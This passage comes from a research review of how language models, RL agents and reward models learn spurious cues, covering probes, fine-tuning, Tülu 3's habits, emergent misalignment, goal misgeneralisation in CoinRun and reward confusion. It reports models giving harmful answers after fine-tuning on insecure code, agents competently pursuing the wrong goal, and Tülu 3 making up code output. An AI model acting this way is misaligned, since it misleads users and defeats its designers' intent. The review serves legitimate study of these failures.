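The probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more, and the margin is the difference between two numbers, one for each feature separately. The size of a feature's effect on the activations is a measure of its availability inside the model. The measured strengths of the probes did track these effect sizes.

This pattern holds less well for fine-tuning. A random string inserted once hardly changes the average activation over a passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to detect it. Activations at the last word of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, predicted the fine-tuning ranking better than the passage average did (rank correlation of 0.85 versus 0.63).

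The language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on lies that also differ in tone from the truthful passages may therefore detect tone instead. Making the weaker feature more blatant, for instance by making every sentence false, moved the fine-tuned models towards it by about 3.7 nats on average and the probes by about 0.2. This reversed the outcome of 58% of the close fine-tuning contests but not the clear ones, where the two features were often 10 to 30 nats apart.

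The ranking was similar in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, learned all the safety-related features more readily during fine-tuning, harmful advice most of all.

### Naming the intended feature

As with the prompts to GPT-3, the researchers tried naming the intended feature. They described it at the start of the prompt, during both fine-tuning and testing, and compared the results with those from a neutral prompt of the same form. Fine-tuned models relied more on the named feature in most contests, including most of those it had been losing. They relied less on some of the strongest features when these were named, perhaps because there was little room for an increase. With the 27-billion-parameter model, naming also worked for harder features such as lying.

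The description hardly affected the probes, even though it came before the passage in the model's input. It changed the model's answer but had little effect on how the model represented the passage, and a probe that averages over the passage uses only that representation. This evidence suggests that fine-tuning has a better chance of learning the intended feature from correlated data when that feature can be described.

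### Reversing the correlation in training

If only strength mattered, the way the features were paired in training would make no difference. In the calculation for probes, reversing the correlation puts the training classes at A − B and −A + B and the test passages at A + B, so the score is still |A|² − |B|². Probes did behave almost the same in both directions.

Fine-tuned models usually learned the same feature when the correlation was reversed, with some clear exceptions. When confident, happy passages had one label and hedged, sad passages the other, the model learned mood. It learned confidence when the pairing was reversed, so that confident passages were sad and hedged ones happy. Reversal also changed which feature the model learned when the pair was sycophancy and hedging, sycophancy and remarks in brackets, or arguing for a thesis and a planted string. For each pair, the correlation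 had a magnitude of 1 and two of the four combinations were missing both before and after reversal, so neither the strength of the correlation nor the number of missing combinations can explain the change.

The exceptions were usually pairs of features whose representations in the model overlap, but other overlapping pairs showed no such effect. The researchers looked for the cause but found nothing conclusive. Overlap between A and B cancels out in the additive calculation, so fine-tuning must be doing something the calculation leaves out, such as weighting a particular combination of the two features.

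### Adding a third combination

In the same experiments, the researchers tested a version of partial exposure by adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and testing on the other. This moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and in 69% of cases the classifier labelled the held-out combination correctly. The classifier failed systematically when the cue had been stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 nats. Most of the failures involved lying and similar safety-related behaviour, and the added combination hardly helped when the cue was leetspeak.

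In the worked example with kernels, too, the outcome depended on how much stronger the cue was. Chan and colleagues' small transformers, which generalised perfectly from their weights, are at the easy end of this range, and the film-review network is at the hard end.

When the researchers instead added individual counterexamples of both missing kinds, the result depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training data. The correlation coefficient depends on that share, so it would be a poor guide to how many counterexamples a dataset needs.

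Results were less consistent when two features were about equally strong. Some 40% of the fine-tuning runs in these cases produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label and used neither feature. In other runs, retraining on the same data changed which feature the model favored. Quite different models can thus have a feature difference near zero, just as they can have a feature-level bias of zero.

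The researchers describe the work as slightly less rigorous than a halfway progress report in a research training programme. People designed the experiments, but an AI system carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher who wrote up the results thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, and puts the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. The writer's biggest worry is the automatically written passages, which got only spot checks. The fit across hundreds of pairs is hard to explain as an accident, but the smaller findings, including the exceptions under reversal, deserve more caution.

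### Three ways of post-training

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by post-training it, and the choice of method could affect how much it relies on a cue. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.
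- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs, only answers marked as good or bad.

Researchers post-trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, each with a spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the examples. In some datasets, the good answers always contained an irrelevant element such as a date. In others, the training data covered only a narrow part of the task, such as sums whose answers lie between 1 and 5. The table gives average accuracy on broader test data for five of the datasets, with 10% and then 90% of the examples affected.

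| Pattern in the training data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good answers contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: answers come late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
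| Documents: the good answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every task, with DPO and KTO ahead in maths and SFT ahead on questions about documents. But most of those gaps already existed when only 10% of the examples were affected, so they are little evidence of how the methods respond to spurious correlations. The change in performance from 10% to 90% is better evidence, and SFT had the two largest drops, both on questions about documents.

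Differences in training also confound that comparison. SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO and KTO made one, and its learning rate was four times that of KTO and nearly seven times that of DPO. The DPO and KTO models may have held up simply because training changed them less. The test can also miss a learned cue that doesn't lower accuracy. For example, a model that has learned to put a date in every answer can still answer correctly. Two of the three instruction-following datasets are uninformative because nearly all the models scored close to zero on them at both levels.

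In the feature-strength experiments, when two features differed greatly in strength, models trained with DPO and models trained with ordinary fine-tuning relied on the same one. Together, the two sets of results give no strong reason to expect that changing the post-training method will stop a model from using a cue.

### Accidental patterns in real post-training data

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated correlations that developers introduce by accident when they assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. If the coding dataset happens to use unusually formal language, formal language becomes a cue for writing code. Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published all of its training data, about 940,000 prompts.

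Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a harmless phrase that has nothing to do with the maths. The phrase appears in more than 100,000 training examples and in the answers to 93% of prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2. Murray and colleagues retrained the model on a grid of datasets, varying how many of these examples kept the phrase and how many had it removed. Without any examples of the phrase, the model never used it. Otherwise, the phrase became more frequent in the model's answers as the number of examples with it rose, and less frequent as the number without it rose.

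The proportions matter here, unlike in an exact fit to the dax and fep data. This is probably because similar prompts now have two different endings, and nothing in the prompt determines which one will follow. No model can predict every such ending correctly, so the best it can do is match the frequencies.

In a second experiment, about 250 training examples taught the model to reject false premises in a particular form of question, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true premises as well, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The form of the question is the cue, and the truth of the premise is the defining feature. The training data lacked questions of this form with true premises, which resembles a missing cell in the two-by-two table. Adding some of these questions, or removing the ones with false premises, made the model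 reject fewer true premises, and it still rejected more than 90% of false ones throughout. Removing the larger dataset that contains the 250 examples, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, also made it reject fewer true premises, so examples that do not contain a cue can strengthen the cue's effect.

Some of these patterns reduce accuracy. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 65% of the answers use a Python library for algebra, and 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a typesetting notation that occurs in 0.07% of the prompts in its other maths data. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it uses the library it makes up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

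Such habits generally persisted through DPO and the reinforcement learning that followed, although some grew weaker and others stronger, with no clear pattern. They appeared in models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, most consistently in the smallest. Putting other text before the question weakened them. Even after sample exchanges in which the assistant rejected a false premise, the model rejected fewer true facts than it did with no examples, presumably because the training data contained this form of question only at the start of a conversation.

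Commercial models have similar quirks. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, "Is 2+5=7?", it answered no in all 20 trials. When they left out the word "Is", it never answered no in 20 trials. Its training data are not public, so its similarity to Tülu 3 is only suggestive evidence of the cause.

### Finding the cue without labels

Most remedies for spurious correlations need someone to identify the cue first, which is hard in data like Tülu 3's. *UNMASK* automates the search for cues that text classifiers rely on. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. The method keeps patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have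 a different label. Finally, another language model edits the pattern out of individual texts while preserving their meaning, and the method concludes that the classifier uses the pattern only if the predicted probability of the label falls.

On MultiNLI's sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that reached the final checks. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same examples, relied on six and was unaffected by patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. On film-review sentiment, the method found patterns that went with the labels but none that the classifier used, and training against them did not help. These are direct examples of a model not using a correlation in its training data. Where the classifier did use the patterns, the programs could sort the training examples into groups for rebalancing. On CivilComments, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the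 same as with hand-labelled groups.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for cues that are harder to put into words than surface patterns, which a short program can detect. Their main case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They treat this as a spurious correlation because every training example both contains insecure code and reads as the work of somebody hiding bad intentions. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the same code did not cause the misalignment when it was presented as teaching material.

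Their method relies on a difference between the two signals. The hidden persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. So they fine-tune the model once, find the direction in which each weight matrix changed most, and throw the fine-tuned weights away. They then fine-tune again from the start and, at every step, remove that direction from the update g:

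g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The unit vectors u and v describe the direction, and the angle brackets measure how much of g lies along it. Anything the original model already represented in that direction stays in place. With enough data, the error in finding the persona's direction is at most about 2T/(S√r). Here S and T are the sizes of the average push from the persona and from the task, and r is the number of roughly equal directions over which the task spreads. If S is five times T and r is 16, the bound is about 0.1, where 0 is a perfect match.

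| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, ordinary → new method | Task score, ordinary → new method |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.0% misaligned answers | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% → 0.5% misaligned answers | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Mostly right-leaning posts about finance | 47.3% → 39.7% right-leaning answers on other topics | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

The model in the last row gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time before any fine-tuning, so the method removed a little over half of the drift. Its finance advice scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, which was better than its score after fine-tuning with either method.

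Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose three datasets that plausibly meet their assumptions. If a task were simple and changed the weights mainly in one direction, the strongest direction would represent the task, and the method would remove what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The calculation cannot show whether a direction is spurious, so they advise checking what it represents before removing it.

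### Training a model on its own answers

Consistency training also needs no correct labels. It trains a model to give consistent answers, for instance by sampling several answers to a question and training the model on its most confident one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on models with deliberately induced faults, one of which was reliance on a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews. In the cue-conflict condition, all training reviews that mentioned the ambiance were positive and all others were negative, while the 4,279 test reviews had the opposite pairing.

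Five of the methods have the model write or select its own training answers. Across 173 runs, they reduced reliance on the word in half of them and increased it in the other half, and no method changed it by as much as 4 percentage points on average. The other two methods train the model to respond similarly to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. The one that matches answers lowered reliance by 13.2 points on average, and the one that matches internal activations raised it by 9.5, but with 20 runs each, neither change was statistically significant. The same set of methods did change other behaviours, usually making sycophancy worse and reducing emergent misalignment.

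The null result is expected if a model already follows the word reliably. Its answers then agree with one another whether or not the word is the right feature to follow, so choosing among them adds no information about the defining feature. A review that praises the food and never mentions the ambiance would add some information, but only if someone labeled it correctly.

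## Agents and reward models trained in correlated environments

An agent is a model that chooses actions. Unlike a classifier, it partly determines what it will observe next, so its behaviour can create or break a spurious correlation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results the designer wants. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the total reward. The defining feature is whatever earns the reward. The cue correlated with it may be the reward's usual location, another part of the environment's state, or a side effect of reaching the goal. The evidence comes from simulations, mostly simple games and small grid worlds.

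### Correlations that the agent produces

*Bad Habits* (2023) uses the term policy confounding for spurious correlations that an agent's own policy helps to create. If a robot always takes the same ten steps to a door, counting steps works as well as looking for the door until a box blocks the usual route. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes such shortcuts as habits that work only along the paths an agent typically follows, so they can fail off those paths even if the environment stays the same.

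An agent's own success can also put it in a situation that was rare in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a grid world where it gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no points, but when a monster hit a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield were destroyed. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

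### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end. Only the coin earned a reward. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random accessible place, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

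The training levels varied enough in layout for the agent to learn to handle new obstacles, but the coin (the defining feature) was always at the end of the level (the cue). Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels cut failures to roughly a third, judging by their graph, and larger shares reduced them further. Still, 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000, so the agent had many counterexamples to learn from.

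Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level, and the agent still learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner used location as a cue unless the cheese was spread over quite a large region during training.

The share of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because an agent that ignores them still runs into some. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.50%. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's reward hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than expected from their invisible-coin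 baseline, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

An agent that learned to "go to the end" could have learned either to move right or to approach the wall there. The agent that Langosco and colleagues tested had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. When they made the end wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. The actor and critic had therefore learned different cues from the same training.

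### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately, because a low reward alone does not distinguish them. In the first, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it has failed to act competently. In the second, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent avoids every obstacle but runs past the coin, so it still has its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

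Shah and colleagues demonstrated two kinds of failure with a single agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, another player visited them correctly, so following that player worked. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they made the other player visit the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully. It kept doing so although its observations included the penalties, and it lost more points than it would have by standing still.

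For a failure to count as goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could pursue the intended goal in the new setting after a little further training. Otherwise, the failure is due to a lack of ability.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by fixed reactions to what is in front of it. If pursuit of a goal makes the path more probable and the reward is low, the test classifies the behaviour as goal misgeneralisation. In a 20-by-20 grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 6.7% for a path that mostly wandered. The researchers generated these paths from simple rules, so the result checks the definition but does not measure how often trained agents fail in this way. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger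 environments.

### When two visible features identify the goal

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent mostly followed colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. The preference can depend on the features and the model, as with feature-level bias in classifiers.

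Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, some with one goal throughout and others with a second goal that replaced the first halfway through training. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave every object a score based on how often the agent chose it, much like the strength scores for text features. The scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them.

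The agents kept their preferences from the first stage after the second stage, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they learned less about the second goal's other feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences. The mazes were deliberately simple, but the result shows that the last training environment alone may not determine which cue an agent follows.

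### Choosing levels that break the correlation

Standard training draws levels from a fixed mixture and maximises the average reward. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and following the cue earns as much as following the goal except in a share α of levels, where the two conflict. An agent that always follows the cue then loses at most α in average reward. If α is 0.001, learning the real goal adds at most 0.001, and training may stop before the agent learns it.

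Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study training that seeks out the conflicting levels. It uses the agent's regret in each level:

regret = best achievable reward − the agent's reward

An adversary selects levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary selects more of those levels.

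In theory, minimizing worst-case regret solves the problem. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level. An agent whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, however rare the conflicting levels were in the original mixture.

In practice, the adversary has to find those levels and estimate their regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three small grid worlds, varying the share of conflicting levels from 0.001% to 10%. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent collected keys and was rewarded only for using them to open chests. Keys were usually scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where collecting all of them wasted time.

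| Training method | Share of conflicting levels at which the agents learned the intended goal |
|---|---|
| Standard training | About 10% in the corner and key tasks, 1% in the dish task |
| All regret-based methods, corner task | 1%, and less for some methods |
| Most advanced method with exact regret, all three tasks | 0.001%, the lowest share above zero that they tested |

The most advanced method, ACCEL, stores levels with high regret and makes small random edits to them. The result in the last row also relied on an algorithm that calculated the best possible reward for each level. Such an algorithm is rarely available outside these simple worlds. A more realistic method estimates the best possible reward from the best the agent has obtained in that level. In the key task, agents rarely did well in conflicting levels by chance, so this method underestimated regret, and ACCEL did worse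 than standard training.

In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a conflicting one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original mixture contained no conflicting levels. The method still needs a reward that is correct in the levels it creates.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that regret-based training can also stall. Once the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible, the adversary keeps selecting levels where the agent cannot improve, even if it could still improve on others. The paper proposes a refined objective that lets learning continue.

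Other methods try to resolve the ambiguity after training. Armstrong and colleagues gave their system images from 50 CoinRun test levels without any rewards, and it produced two candidate goals. A person chose the right one from two pictures, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Their algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to examine. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved performance. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made mistakes, and that state did not seem to represent the coin at all.

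### Correlations between parts of the state

A cue can also be part of the information an agent needs. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of spurious correlation. In a distraction correlation, a relevant part of the state is correlated with an irrelevant one, such as heavy traffic with daylight, and ignoring the irrelevant part can solve the problem. In a composition correlation, both parts matter, as when a robot has to open a door and the handle's position is correlated with the door's, so the agent can't solve the problem by ignoring one of them.

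The paper's eight tasks run in driving and robot-arm simulators, and the correlation is changed for the test. The table compares SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with RSC-SAC, the method the paper proposes. Rewards are scaled so that SAC's reward in the original environment is 1.

| Task | Correlation | SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Distraction | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
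| CarType | Distraction | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | Distraction | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wipe | Distraction | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | Composition | 0.13 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | Composition | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Stack | Composition | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Door | Composition | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC creates new combinations of state values by replacing one number in a recorded state with the value from another state that differs greatly in that number but is otherwise similar. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and generated data. Results were good when 20% to 70% of the data were altered, but performance fell in both environments above 80%.

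The model is partly meant to leave out unnecessary links between variables. A version of SAC with a penalty for using more inputs did better on distraction correlations but not on composition correlations, as the distinction between them would suggest. Methods designed to withstand small random changes sometimes did worse than SAC. In the lifting task, for example, one scored 0.31 after the shift, while SAC scored 0.58.

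The swaps can also break real causal links, such as the one between a car's speed and its next position. The simulators are more realistic than grid worlds, but the agents received short lists of numbers instead of camera images. Swapping a single feature would be much harder in images.

### Setting one feature at a time

Experimenters can use the same idea to test an agent that has already been trained. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a medical system that recommends urgent care for arm pain because arm pain often accompanies heart attacks. To test for this, an experimenter can take a heart-attack patient's record, set arm pain to "absent" and leave the rest unchanged. This intervention breaks the link between the feature and its causes but leaves the feature's own effects in place.

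The method starts from states that the agent values more highly than any state it can reach in one step, since these often coincide with completing a task or part of one. It changes one feature at a time, trying each possible value, so ten features with five values each give 50 test environments per state. To reduce this number, it keeps only the altered states that were rare or absent in the agent's experience. It then runs the agent from each of these.

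An agent may do poorly in an altered environment because it relied on a spurious correlation or because the intervention made the task harder or impossible. If the intervention moves the goal behind a wall, every agent will fail. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore also train policies that receive only some of the features. If one of these does much better than the original agent in the same altered environment, the task is still possible, and ignoring a feature would have helped.

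The features an agent should use can differ between states. Arm pain should not affect the treatment of a heart attack, but it matters for an arm injury, so removing it in every state would be a mistake. The method was tested in a taxi game and a small traffic world. Searching every subset of features soon becomes impractical as features are added, since ten features already have 1,024 subsets.

### Reward models that learn the wrong reward

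Sometimes designers cannot write down the reward and instead train a reward model on people's judgements of which of two recorded runs is better. The agent then trains on the model's predictions. In the usual formula, if R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two runs, the probability that a person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the better run always has more of both the defining feature and the cue, a model can fit these comparisons with either.

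*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies reward confusion in six small grid-world tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stays still. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water indicates success. A reward model that has learned to reward calm water will also reward an agent for stopping anywhere else. The environment is the same in training and testing, and the correlation breaks because the agent's behaviour changes.

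In the other three tasks, the goal had its usual position or colour with 90% probability in training, and the test changed this. The researchers compared standard preference learning with a method that selects the runs whose ranking would be most informative for the reward model, then places each one in an ordered list. Each placement also provides comparisons with the other runs.

| Task | Cue | Average return, standard | Average return, new method |
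|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.90 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.17 | 11.78 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.70 | 17.65 |
| Lava with a movable goal | Goal's usual position | 3.51 | 7.21 |
| Fetch a key | Key's usual colour | 10.60 | 11.52 |
| Go to a door | Door's usual wall | 1.58 | 1.67 |

The averages come from only five runs per method, and the researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The differences depended mainly on how many of the five reward models had learned the cue. In the lava task, returns under standard training had a standard deviation of 12.83, larger than their average, because some runs succeeded and others rewarded the wrong behaviour. The new method also relies on fairly consistent judgements, since misplacing one run in the list produces many wrong comparisons.
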